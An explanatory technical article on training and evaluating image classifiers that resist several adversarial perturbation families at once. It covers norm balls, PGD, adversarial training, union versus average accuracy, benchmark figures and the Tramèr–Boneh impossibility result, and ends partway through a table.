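# Defending one image classifier against several families of adversarial perturbation

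## Background: adversarial perturbations and why most defences cover one family

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an image, usually too small for a person to care about, that makes the classifier return a wrong label. The changed image is called an adversarial example. Some defences work fairly well, but most of them work against only one kind of perturbation. A network that withstands a faint change to every pixel will usually fail when the attacker makes a large change to a few pixels instead. Since about 2019, a smaller line of research has tried to build a single classifier that withstands several kinds of perturbation, and to test whether it does.

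*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives a definition general enough for all these kinds. It starts from a set S of changes that the attacker may make to an image x. An adversarial example is an image x + r, for some change r in S, that the classifier mislabels. (For a rotation, the plus sign means applying the rotation to x rather than adding numbers pixel by pixel.) The set S is a perturbation family, such as all faint noise up to some strength or all rotations by a few degrees. Many papers call this a threat model.

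### Norms and balls

Most families in the literature limit the size of the change, so they need a way to measure size. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each. That makes 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 changes to those numbers, and three norms are in common use for its size:

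$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The l_p ball of radius ε_p contains every perturbation whose size in the l_p norm is at most ε_p:

$$B_p(\epsilon_p)=\{\delta:\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon_p\}$$

An l_infinity limit caps the change to each value separately, so the attacker can change all 3,072 values slightly, adding faint noise across the whole picture. An l_1 limit caps only the total size of the changes, so the attacker can concentrate them on a handful of values and move those from one end of the scale to the other. An l_2 limit falls between the two, because squaring makes a large change to a single value use up much of the limit, while many small changes can still add up.

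The most common radii for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for l_infinity, 0.5 for l_2 and 12 for l_1. Shifting every value by 8/255 exactly reaches the l_infinity limit, but this perturbation has an l_1 size of about 96, eight times the l_1 radius, and an l_2 size of about 1.7, more than three times the l_2 radius. Turning four black pixels white has an l_1 size of exactly 12, but it changes twelve values by their full range, about 32 times the l_infinity limit. No ball contains another at these radii, so a defender who wants to cover all three cannot simply pick the largest.

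### PGD and adversarial training

Finding an adversarial example is a search inside the ball for a perturbation that makes the classifier's loss large, the loss being a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The standard search procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from some δ in the ball, it repeats the update

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{B_p(\epsilon_p)}\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\, s_p\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

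Here f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, y is the correct label, L is the loss and α is the step size. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, s_p turns it into a step that suits the norm, and the projection Π moves the result to the nearest point of the ball if it falls outside.

For l_infinity, the step is the sign of the gradient at each value, and the projection clips each change to the range from −ε to ε. For l_2, the attack scales the gradient to length one, takes a step, and shrinks the whole perturbation if it exceeds the allowed length. For l_1, the steepest step changes only one value at a time, and Tramèr and Boneh found ordinary PGD inefficient. They replaced it with the Sparse l_1 Descent attack, which moves every value whose gradient is above a chosen percentile and then projects.

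Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Aleksander Madry and colleagues formulated it in 2018 as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization over Δ, the set of allowed perturbations, and the defender solves the outer minimization. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights to classify the perturbed images correctly. It has to run the attack again for each batch because every update changes which perturbations succeed. With ten PGD steps per batch, a common number on CIFAR-10, adversarial training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

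For several families, the formula stays the same and Δ becomes the union of the balls. This union is not convex and has no natural step rule of its own. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2022) describe maximising the loss efficiently over this union as non-trivial. The training schemes for several families are mostly different ways of approximating this inner maximum.

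### Four accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack found within one family. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, because the search for attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist. The gap between the measured and true values can be very large if the model's gradients give the search poor directions, a problem called gradient masking.

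Most papers now use AutoAttack to make their results comparable. It is an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

Robust accuracy against several families can be summarised in two ways. Average robust accuracy is the mean of the separate robust accuracies. Union accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every family, so one successful attack of any kind makes the image a failure. Tramèr and Boneh define both (as error rates) and regard the union as the more natural measure for security, because a real attacker can choose the family that works best on each image. They note that the average shows the trade-off between the families more clearly.

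Take ten test images and two families. Six images keep their correct label under the l_infinity attack, seven under the l_1 attack, and five under both. The robust accuracies are 60% and 70%, the average is 65%, and the union accuracy is 50%. (One image resists only the l_infinity attack, two resist only the l_1 attack and two resist neither.)

Nobody could have worked out the 50% from the 60% and the 70%. If the six and the seven overlap as little as ten images allow, they have 6 + 7 − 10 = 3 images in common and the union accuracy is 30%. If all of the six are among the seven, it is 60%. The average is 65% in every case. In general, with robust accuracies a and b written as fractions, the union accuracy u satisfies

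$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ u\ \le\ \min(a,b)$$

A paper that reports only the separate figures for each family, or only their average, omits the number a defender would most like to know.

### How badly one family's training transfers to another

Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18, a small standard network, on CIFAR-10 against one norm at a time, then attacked each trained network in all three norms, at the radii given above. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

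| Training attack | Clean | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 38.0 | 6.3 |
| l_2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 40.5 | 20.9 |
| l_1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 48.8 | 22.1 |

Training against l_infinity attacks gives 48.1% robust accuracy against those attacks and 6.3% against l_1 attacks. Training against l_1 attacks gives 59.5% against l_1 and 22.1% against l_infinity. Croce and Hein find this unsurprising because the two kinds of perturbation are so different. An l_infinity attack at 8/255 changes no value by more than 8/255, so the training data contains no examples of the large changes to individual values that l_1 attacks typically make.

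Robustness transfers better to the l_2 norm. The l_1-trained network reaches 64.9% accuracy against l_2 attacks, less than four points below the network trained on them. But robustness largely fails to transfer between l_1 and l_∞, so an attacker can often succeed by using whichever of those two norms the network was not trained on.

The union column also shows how an average can mislead. The l_1-trained network leads the l_2-trained one by more than eight points in average robust accuracy (48.8% to 40.5%), but by only 1.2 points in union accuracy. The l_infinity-trained and l_1-trained networks each have a union accuracy equal to the lowest of their three robust accuracies, which is the highest value the inequality allows. Practically every image they classify correctly under the most damaging attack, they also classify correctly under the other two. The l_2-trained network's union accuracy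 is 20.9%, slightly below its lowest robust accuracy of 25.3%, because it misclassifies some images under the l_infinity attack that it classifies correctly under the l_1 attack.

These are small networks, but the larger models that Croce and Hein tested, on 1,000 images each, were also much less robust to l_1 than to l_infinity perturbations. Five published CIFAR-10 networks trained against l_infinity perturbations had between 50.9% and 65.6% robust accuracy in that norm and between 5.0% and 10.8% against l_1. The most robust of them in l_infinity, a very large WideResNet-70-16, had 8.1% against l_1. On ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs in a thousand classes, two ResNet-50 networks with 29.8% and 36.7% against l_infinity had 0.0% against l_1, and two vision transformers (a newer type of architecture) had about 3%. The ImageNet tests used different radii, so these percentages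 are not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 ones.

A defence trained on one l_p ball can protect even less against families outside the l_p balls. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Robustness Against Single Attack Types*, cite a network trained against l_2 perturbations of radius 0.5 that kept 66.65% robust accuracy on those perturbations but 0.76% on spatial attacks, which move pixels instead of recolouring them. Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on images corrupted without an attacker. In *RobustBench*, a public benchmark with a collection of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 images under heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks with l_infinity training classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, though, and adversarial training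 helps on average across all the corruptions in that test set.

A defender also can't simply train one classifier per family and combine them. Tramèr and Boneh note that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to a single type of perturbation, may be robust to neither. The attacker targets the combined output, and a perturbation that causes a large error in one classifier can be enough to make that output wrong.

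### Why most work stays with one family

Given such figures it may seem odd that most defences still aim at a single norm. There are good practical reasons for it.

An l_p ball with a fixed radius precisely defines a set of perturbations. Two laboratories that both write "l_infinity, 8/255" mean the same set, and projecting onto it takes one line of code. The set of changes that a person would not notice is closer to what people care about, but nobody can project onto it. Provable defences depend even more on the geometry because, as Dai and colleagues explain, their guarantees derive from the properties of one particular attack space.

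The 2018 recipe for adversarial training also worked, when few other defences did. A copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from late 2020 gives the CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Four other defences on the list, all from 2019 and 2020, have robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%. Croce and Hein wrote in 2022 that adversarial training remained the only general method that ensured robustness across architectures and datasets. The obvious way to make progress was to improve the recipe within the same ball, and researchers did. By 2024 the best RobustBench entry at 8/255 had reached 73.71% robust accuracy, and the best l_2 entry had reached 84.97%.

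Leaderboards reinforced the habit of defending against one family. Researchers submitting to RobustBench, the benchmark of Croce and colleagues, choose one of three threat models: l_infinity, l_2, or common corruptions such as fog and blur, which involve no attacker. Croce and colleagues chose these because they were the most studied, which was sensible but also kept research focused on them. In 2020 the maintainers wrote that they planned to extend the benchmark beyond l_p balls. They later added corruption rankings, but each adversarial ranking still uses a single norm. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models in four adversarial tracks as of July 2026, with 166 in the three l_infinity tracks and 20 in the l_2 track. Each track used one norm at one radius. There was no l_1 track and no ranking by union accuracy, and the newest CIFAR-10 entries dated from 2024. His top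 CIFAR-10 figure is 75.28%, but Croce and colleagues list the same network at 73.10%, so the exact record is a little uncertain.

MultiRobustBench is a public ranking of CIFAR-10 defences tested against nine attack types, each at twenty strengths. The attacks include perturbations bounded in the three norms, elastic distortion, recolouring and attacks through JPEG compression. It ranks defences separately by average and worst-case performance.

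Training against several families also takes longer, because each further family means another attack on every batch. Croce and Hein measured 151 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images) for l_infinity training of the ResNet-18 on a single graphics card, and 466 seconds when they ran all three attacks and kept the worst. That increase is manageable at this scale. On ImageNet, however, they report about 6 hours per epoch for l_infinity or l_2 training and about 20 hours for l_1, where the attack needs more steps. Running all three on every image would take roughly 30 hours per epoch. Faster schemes exist, but a group that already needs most of its hardware for one norm has little reason to start with three.

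### The argument over single-norm research

Dai and colleagues argue that the field should nevertheless move beyond defending against a single known attack space. They describe the usual setting as a game in which the defender knows the attack space and trains a model for it, and the attacker then picks any search procedure within that space. The defender wins if the error on attacked images and the error on clean images both stay below thresholds that the task can tolerate. They object to confining the attacker to that one space. Published attacks already include spatial distortions, colour shifts, JPEG artefacts and simulated weather, and an attacker need not use the one the defender prepared for. They think a good score in the single-attack game therefore creates a false sense of security.

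They propose three lines of work in its place. The first is defending against several known attacks at once, the second is resisting attacks the defender did not foresee, and the third is a setting they call continual adaptive robustness. In that setting, new attacks keep appearing, and the defender has to update a deployed model quickly without losing its resistance to earlier attacks.

Their argument makes two claims. The first is that a test in the norm used for training is a poor guide to robustness in general, which the transfer figures support very clearly. The second is that attackers will in practice switch to whatever works. They plausibly could, but accuracies on CIFAR-10 cannot show how often they do.

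The case for single-norm work is that it provides a controlled test problem and was never meant to describe real attackers. Croce and colleagues justify their benchmark by noting that, across more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, it is often unclear which approaches work and which only seem to because their robustness has been overestimated. A fixed norm, a fixed radius and a standard attack can expose failures like those of the defences that scored near zero in 2020. Croce and colleagues also list uses for l_p-robust networks that have little to do with security, including transfer learning and more interpretable models.

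Testing against a single norm can rule out a defence, and it takes less compute than testing against several. Each ball is part of the union, so union accuracy can never exceed the robust accuracy in any one norm. A defence that fails against l_infinity alone therefore also fails against l_infinity and l_1 together. But a defence that does well against l_infinity can still fail against l_1, as the networks with 8% accuracy against l_1 did. A high rank in an l_infinity table is compatible with almost any l_1 accuracy, so a reader who wants to know the l_1 accuracy has to run the l_1 attack.

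## Choosing the perturbation families and their sizes

Before training one classifier to resist several perturbation families, a defender must choose the families and a size for each. These choices can affect the final union accuracy more than the training method does.

### The usual radii

Work on several norms has mostly settled on the CIFAR-10 radii given earlier (12 for l_1, 0.5 for l_2 and 8/255 for l_infinity) and, for ImageNet, on 255, 2 and 4/255. The fractions come from the way computers store images. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is a shift of eight brightness levels. The table converts each radius into such levels, first for an attacker who spends the whole allowance on as few values as possible, then for one who spreads it evenly. (The ImageNet rows assume the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels.)

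| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Concentrated | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l_1 | 12 | 4 of 1,024 pixels from black to white | 1.0 level per value |
| CIFAR-10 | l_2 | 0.5 | one colour value of one pixel by half its range | 2.3 levels per value |
| CIFAR-10 | l_infinity | 8/255 | never more than 8 levels on any value | 8 levels per value |
| ImageNet | l_1 | 255 | 85 of 50,176 pixels from black to white | 0.4 levels per value |
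| ImageNet | l_2 | 2 | 4 colour values through their full range | 1.3 levels per value |
| ImageNet | l_infinity | 4/255 | never more than 4 levels on any value | 4 levels per value |

At these sizes, a person may not notice an l_infinity perturbation. The stray dots of a concentrated l_1 perturbation are visible but rarely hide what the picture shows.

The CIFAR-10 radii are conventions. Croce and Hein say the l_1 radius of 12 is commonly used, and Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, credit all three values to Tramèr and Boneh. Neither paper derives the values from human vision or from what attackers do. The l_1 radius has also varied. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) lists models trained on all three norms with an l_1 radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8.

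For ImageNet, 4/255 was already standard when Croce and Hein added the other two radii in 2022. They chose 2 for l_2 partly because robust accuracy at that radius was still around 40%. This is sensible, since a radius at which every model scores zero cannot separate good defences from bad ones, but it is unrelated to whether the perturbation is visible. Their other reason was geometric, and the calculation appears below.

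Jiang and Singh measured how much the radii matter by changing one at a time and retraining a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They used extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), Croce and Hein's method of training only on l_1 and l_infinity attacks. Raising the l_infinity radius from 2/255 to 16/255 lowered union accuracy from 55.4% to 18.7%. Raising the l_1 radius from 6 to 18 lowered it only from 42.8% to 38.0%, because the l_infinity attack already caused most of the misclassifications. Union accuracies measured at different radii are therefore not comparable.

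The hardest family can also change with the radii and the dataset. Croce and Hein found that l_infinity was the hardest of the three norms on CIFAR-10 for networks trained on several of them. On ImageNet the hardest was l_1, where their best network had 28.4% robust accuracy, compared with 36.4% against l_infinity.

### When one ball contains another

A family adds nothing to the union if another family on the list already contains it. For l_1 and l_infinity this is easy to check. No single value can change by more than the total change, so if ε_1 is no larger than ε_∞, the whole l_1 ball lies inside the l_infinity ball. At the other extreme, an l_infinity attacker who moves all d values of the image by the full ε_∞ reaches an l_1 size of dε_∞, and cannot go higher. If ε_1 is at least that large, the l_infinity ball lies inside the l_1 ball. The defender faces two separate families only if

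$$\epsilon_\infty<\epsilon_1<d\,\epsilon_\infty$$

On CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε_∞ = 8/255, the upper limit is 96.38, and the usual l_1 radius of 12 is far below it. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, give the condition for any two norms with p < q:

$$\epsilon_q<\epsilon_p<d^{\,1/p-1/q}\,\epsilon_q$$

With ε_∞ = 8/255, this puts the l_2 radius between 0.031 and 1.74. With ε_2 = 0.5, it puts the l_1 radius between 0.5 and 27.7. They also looked at attacks on ordinarily trained networks, using the radii from their experiments. None of the l_1 adversarial examples fell inside the l_infinity ball, and none of the l_infinity examples fell inside the l_1 ball.

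A small change of radius can make a family redundant without anyone noticing. In one of their CIFAR-10 settings, Jiang and Singh lower ε_∞ to 2/255 and leave ε_2 at 0.5. Every l_infinity perturbation of that radius has an l_2 size of at most about 0.43, so the l_2 ball contains the l_infinity ball. A perfect l_2 attack would therefore break every image that the l_infinity attack breaks. As expected, their E-AT network had higher robust accuracy against l_infinity (73.3%) than against l_2 (64.1%).

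### How much l_2 robustness follows from l_1 and l_infinity

Two families can also cover a third between them when neither contains it alone. Suppose a classifier keeps the correct label everywhere in the l_1 ball and everywhere in the l_infinity ball. The label is then also safe in any l_2 ball that fits inside the union of the two. Croce and Hein proved in 2019 that the largest such l_2 ball has radius

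$$r_{\text{union}}=\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2+\frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}$$

The smallest l_2 perturbation outside both the l_1 and l_infinity balls moves one value just past ε_∞ and spreads the rest of the l_1 allowance evenly over all the other values. On CIFAR-10, it changes one value by eight levels and each of the other 3,071 by about one level. Its l_2 norm is 0.218 (a simplified upper bound in the 2022 paper gives 0.219). This is less than half the usual l_2 radius of 0.5, so by this calculation the defender still needs the l_2 attack.

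For a linear classifier the guarantee reaches much further. Such a classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary. If both balls lie on the same side of it, every straight line from a point in one ball to a point in the other lies on that side as well. Together these lines fill the convex hull of the union, the smallest convex set that contains both balls. The largest l_2 ball inside the hull has radius

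$$r_{\text{hull}}=\frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^2}}$$

where α is the fractional part of ε_1/ε_∞. On CIFAR-10 the ratio is 382.5, so α is 0.5 and the radius is 12/√382.25 ≈ 0.614. (Croce and Hein print 0.6178, but their formula gives 0.614 at these radii.) That exceeds 0.5, so a linear classifier that withstands the usual l_1 and l_infinity attacks also withstands the usual l_2 attack.

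A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Let w be the weights of the linear classifier and m its margin, the amount by which its score can fall before the label changes. An l_1 attack can lower the score by at most ε_1‖w‖_∞, and an l_infinity attack by at most ε_∞‖w‖_1. If the classifier withstands both, neither product exceeds m. For any list of numbers, ‖w‖_2² is at most ‖w‖_1‖w‖_∞, and therefore

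$$\|w\|_2\le\frac{m}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}}$$

An l_2 attack needs a perturbation of size m/‖w‖_2 to reach the boundary, and this size is at least √(ε_1ε_∞). The lower bound is 0.6136 on CIFAR-10, where the correction for α changes only the fourth decimal place. On ImageNet it is √(255 × 4/255) = 2, which is the geometric reason for the l_2 radius that Croce and Hein chose there.

The hull radius does not depend on d, the number of values in an image, whereas the union radius shrinks as d grows. Croce and Hein found that, at the radii that maximize the ratio between the two, the hull radius is about 3.8 times the union radius for MNIST (small pictures of handwritten digits, with 784 values each) and about 5.3 times for CIFAR-10 (3,072 values). At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, it is 2.8 times.

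### Why the hull is only a rule of thumb for deep networks

Deep networks have curved or folded boundaries, so the argument does not carry over directly. A network built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, divides the space of images into many regions and is linear within each. The hull guarantee holds if the region around an image contains both balls, but ordinary adversarial training does not ensure that. Croce and Hein's certified training is meant to widen the regions for this purpose. For networks in general, they offered the hull radius as a conjecture.

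Croce and Hein tested whether the hull or the union determines l_2 robustness by varying both radii while keeping their product fixed. They took a ResNet-18 already robust to l_infinity attacks and trained it for three more epochs with E-AT, using pairs of radii that ran from 16/255 for l_infinity and 6 for l_1 to 4/255 and 24. Every pair has the same hull radius, apart from the small correction for α, but the union radius ranges from about 0.12 to about 0.43 (they print 0.13 and 0.44). The networks had similar curves of robust accuracy against l_2 radius, with small drops that Croce and Hein attribute to lower clean accuracy. The curves should have differed greatly if the union determined l_2 robustness.

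One weakness of the test is that the starting network already had 59.8% robust accuracy against l_2 attacks of radius 0.5, so some of the final l_2 robustness may be left over from that. This is less of a concern because a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with E-AT reached 66.4% against l_2 attacks without seeing any in training, compared with 68.7% for a network trained on l_2 attacks alone.

They also trained a network on the most damaging of the three attacks for each image and recorded which attack that was. It was the l_infinity attack most often, three to four times as often as the l_1 attack. It was almost never the l_2 attack, so leaving that one out would have changed few training examples. All this evidence comes from small networks on CIFAR-10, and it supports the hull radius as a good guide there, but not a guarantee.

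### When l_2 needs its own attack

Croce and Hein's rule, drawn from the geometry, is to leave the l_2 attack out of training if ε_2 is below the hull radius. Here ε_2 = 1.5 is well above the hull radius of 0.614, so a defender should train on l_2 attacks too. Jiang and Singh trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with E-AT, keeping the usual l_1 and l_infinity radii, and tested it at four l_2 radii. E-AT doesn't use the l_2 radius, so the training runs differed only by chance. Their figures are percentages.

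| l_2 radius | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 41.3 | 75.6 | 52.9 | 40.5 |
| 0.75 | 41.2 | 57.6 | 53.0 | 40.5 |
| 1.0 | 41.0 | 47.3 | 52.8 | 40.3 |
| 1.5 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 25.5 |

Union accuracy stays at about 40% up to an l_2 radius of 1.0, even though this exceeds the hull radius of 0.614. Robust accuracy against l_2 falls at 0.75 and 1.0 but stays above accuracy against l_infinity, which limits union accuracy. Accuracy against l_2 becomes the lowest only at 1.5, where union accuracy also falls. The hull radius is thus a cautious threshold. Below it, the l_2 attack is probably unnecessary, and somewhat above it, leaving the attack out may still make little difference to union accuracy.

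At 1.5, the omission reduces robustness substantially. When Jiang and Singh trained on the worst of all three attacks instead, accuracy against l_2 rose from 25.5% to 35.7% and union accuracy from 25.5% to 35.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 74.6%.

### Choosing two families by volume

Jiang and Singh propose a different shortcut for RAMP, their training method, which concentrates on two norms at a time. They compute the volume of each norm's ball and keep the two norms whose balls are largest. They reason that a larger ball gives the attacker more room to search, and that the hull of the two largest balls mostly includes the smallest. They report that this selects l_1 and l_infinity at the usual CIFAR-10 radii, l_1 and l_2 when ε_∞ is lowered to 2/255, and l_2 and l_infinity when ε_2 is raised to 1.5.

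The standard volume formulas do not agree with the first of these. For even d they are

$$V_1=\frac{(2\epsilon_1)^d}{d!},\qquad V_2=\frac{\pi^{d/2}\,\epsilon_2^{\,d}}{(d/2)!},\qquad V_\infty=(2\epsilon_\infty)^d$$

The volumes are too small to read easily, so it is simpler to compare the edge lengths of cubes with the same volumes. At the usual radii, the edges are 0.063 for l_infinity, 0.037 for l_2 and 0.021 for l_1. The two largest balls are therefore l_infinity and l_2, and the rule as stated would drop l_1. That would be a bad choice, because networks trained only on l_infinity are least robust to l_1 attacks. The formulas do give the reported pairs for the other two settings.

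At the usual radii, Jiang and Singh use the pair that the hull argument recommends, so the mismatch does not undermine their training results. But it does make volume hard to trust as a general rule. In thousands of dimensions, a ball can have a tiny volume and still extend far in a few directions, and an l_1 attacker needs only those directions.

The claim about the hull is also doubtful at ε_2 = 1.5. Turning one black pixel white has an l_1 size of 3, well within the limit of 12, but the change lies outside the hull of the l_2 and l_infinity balls. RAMP still reached 51.1% accuracy against l_1 attacks and 37.1% union accuracy at this ε_2, without training on l_1 attacks. Leaving l_1 out of training worked because the l_2 and l_infinity attacks were harder, even though the hull of their balls did not contain the l_1 ball.

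### Families outside the l_p balls

Many changes that leave a picture recognisable are large in every l_p norm. Shifting a fine black-and-white checkerboard sideways by one square changes every pixel from black to white or white to black, yet a person sees the same pattern. Defenders who care about such changes have to define perturbation families without relying on l_p norms.

Rotation and translation are the simplest geometric perturbations. The attacker chooses an angle and two offsets, and the limits on those three numbers define the family. Because there are only three numbers, the attacker can try a grid of combinations. Spatial warping lets each pixel move a short distance independently, then interpolates the new image from the moved pixels. The best-known attack of this kind is StAdv. Elastic distortion also moves pixels, but it smooths the movements so that neighbouring pixels move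 together.

Colour attacks change an image's colours but not its shapes. ReColor, the colour attack in MultiRobustBench, shifts pixel colours within a set limit. A simpler version shifts the hue of the whole image by one amount. Dai and colleagues consider whole-image rotations and hue shifts weaker than StAdv and ReColor, which optimise over individual pixels. A defence that withstands a few degrees of rotation may therefore still fail against StAdv's warping.

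In a JPEG attack, the attacker converts the image into the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses, changes them within a norm limit, and converts the image back. The changes look like the ripples and blocks in a badly compressed photograph. MultiRobustBench includes one version with an l_infinity limit and one with an l_1 limit.

Perceptual distance is meant to cover many kinds of change with a single measure. The usual choice is LPIPS, which passes both images through a trained neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal activations are. It follows human judgements of similarity more closely than the l_p norms do. But a ball in LPIPS distance has no simple shape in pixel space, which makes projection hard. MultiRobustBench runs two LPIPS attacks and counts an image as broken if either succeeds.

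The sizes of these families are measured in different units. Jiang and Singh set both the elastic attack and the l_infinity JPEG attack to 0.125 in their tests, but the first number limits how far pixels move and the second limits how much the JPEG coefficients change. They set an artificial fog attack to 12, which is unrelated to an l_1 radius of 12. The geometry of the l_1 and l_infinity balls doesn't help compare these sizes either, because a warp or a rotation does not define a norm ball around the image.

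Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how hard each attack is to resist. They train a ResNet-18 on an attack at a given size and use its error on that attack as the attack's strength. This puts warps and pixel noise on one scale, but it requires training a separate network for every attack and size. The scale also depends on how well a ResNet-18 learns to resist each attack. It doesn't account for visibility, so one attack may be much more visible to a person than another of equal strength.

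Existing defences cover the spatial families least when compared with networks trained for each attack. Dai and colleagues divided each defence's robust accuracy on an attack by that of the network trained for that attack, then averaged over the twenty sizes. The best of 16 defences scored 38.48 out of 100 on elastic attacks and 50.35 on StAdv. None of the 16 had trained on either family, so a defender who expects warped images has good reason to include one of them.

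## How far one model can resist two families at once

When a classifier trained on one family fails against another, the cause may be its training or a limit that no training can overcome. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proved that such a limit exists in a simple artificial classification problem, where no classifier can resist two particular families at once. They then measured how far jointly trained networks fall short on real images.

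### One strong feature and many weak ones

The problem comes from Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, who had used it to study the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has d + 1 features, which stand in for pixel values:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p_0\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

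The strong feature x_0 matches the label with probability p_0. Each weak feature is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 and a small mean that has the same sign as the label. Given the label, all the features are independent. The constant α sets how informative the weak features are together.

Let d = 10,000 and α = 2, so that η = 0.02. Each weak feature has the same sign as the label only 50.8% of the time, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that returns the sign of this sum is wrong only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it is 97.7% accurate. A classifier that returns the sign of x_0 has the same clean accuracy if p_0 = 0.977.

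For the classifier that sums the 10,000 weak features, an l_1 attack of radius 2 can lower the mean sum only from 200 to 198. An l_infinity attack of radius 0.04 lowers each feature by 0.04, which reduces the sum by 400 and moves its mean to −200. For the classifier that reads x_0, the same l_infinity attack only changes a 1 to 0.96, but the l_1 attack can put its whole perturbation on x_0 and turn the 1 into −1.

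| Classifier | Clean | l_infinity, radius 0.04 | l_1, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 |
| Sign of x_0 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

Both radii are small compared with the input. A shift of 0.04 is 4% of a weak feature's standard deviation, and an l_1 size of 2 is about 0.025% of a typical input's l_1 size, which is close to 8,000.

### Theorem 1: no classifier resists both attacks

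A better classifier might combine the strong and weak features and resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 rules this out. For every classifier f on this distribution, with an l_infinity radius of 2η and an l_1 radius of 2, the error rates R under the strongest attacks satisfy

$$\tfrac12\big(R_\infty(f)+R_1(f)\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12$$

The proof needs only one fixed attack from each family:

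$$r_\infty=(0,\,-2y\eta,\dots,-2y\eta),\qquad r_1=(-2x_0,\,0,\dots,0)$$

The l_infinity attack moves the mean of every weak feature from yη to −yη and does not change x_0. The l_1 attack only reverses x_0.

Applying r_∞ to an input with label +1 leaves its strong feature with the distribution of class +1 but gives its weak features the distribution of class −1. Applying r_1 to an input with label −1 reverses the strong feature x_0, giving it the distribution of class +1, and leaves the weak features with the distribution of class −1. The two attacked inputs therefore have the same distribution, although their correct labels are opposite.

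Since the distributions match, the classifier answers +1 with the same probability in both cases. Call it a. Let b be the corresponding probability for the opposite pair, an input labelled −1 under r_∞ and an input labelled +1 under r_1. The accuracies under the two attacks are then

$$A_\infty=\tfrac12a+\tfrac12(1-b),\qquad A_1=\tfrac12b+\tfrac12(1-a),\qquad A_\infty+A_1=1$$

The proof in Tramèr and Boneh's appendix follows the same steps. The strongest attacks in each family lower accuracy at least as much as these two, so the robust accuracies add up to at most 1 and the average error is at least one half. The worked example is consistent with this bound. Under these fixed attacks, the classifier that sums the weak features scores 2.3% and 97.7%, and the one that reads x_0 scores 97.7% and 2.3%. The latter still scores 2.3% under r_1 because r_1 corrects the few inputs on which x_0 was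 already wrong.

Union error is never lower than average error, so union accuracy cannot exceed 50% here. A classifier that always answers +1 also achieves 50%.

Tramèr and Boneh call two families mutually exclusive perturbations if every classifier has an average error of at least 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of classes. This threshold equals the error of random guessing when there are two classes, but with ten classes it is only 10%, far below the 90% error of random guessing, so the term is mainly useful for two-class problems.

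### The result depends on the norms and the radii

The conflict arises because different norms put a different price on the same change. Reversing x_0 has a size of 2 in every norm. Reversing the means of all the weak features has an l_p size of

$$2\eta\, d^{1/p}=2\alpha\, d^{\,1/p-1/2}$$

which gives these values for d = 10,000 and α = 2:

| Norm | Size of reversing x_0 | Size of reversing all weak features |
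|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 2 | 400 |
| l_4/3 | 2 | 40 |
| l_2 | 2 | 4 |
| l_4 | 2 | 0.4 |
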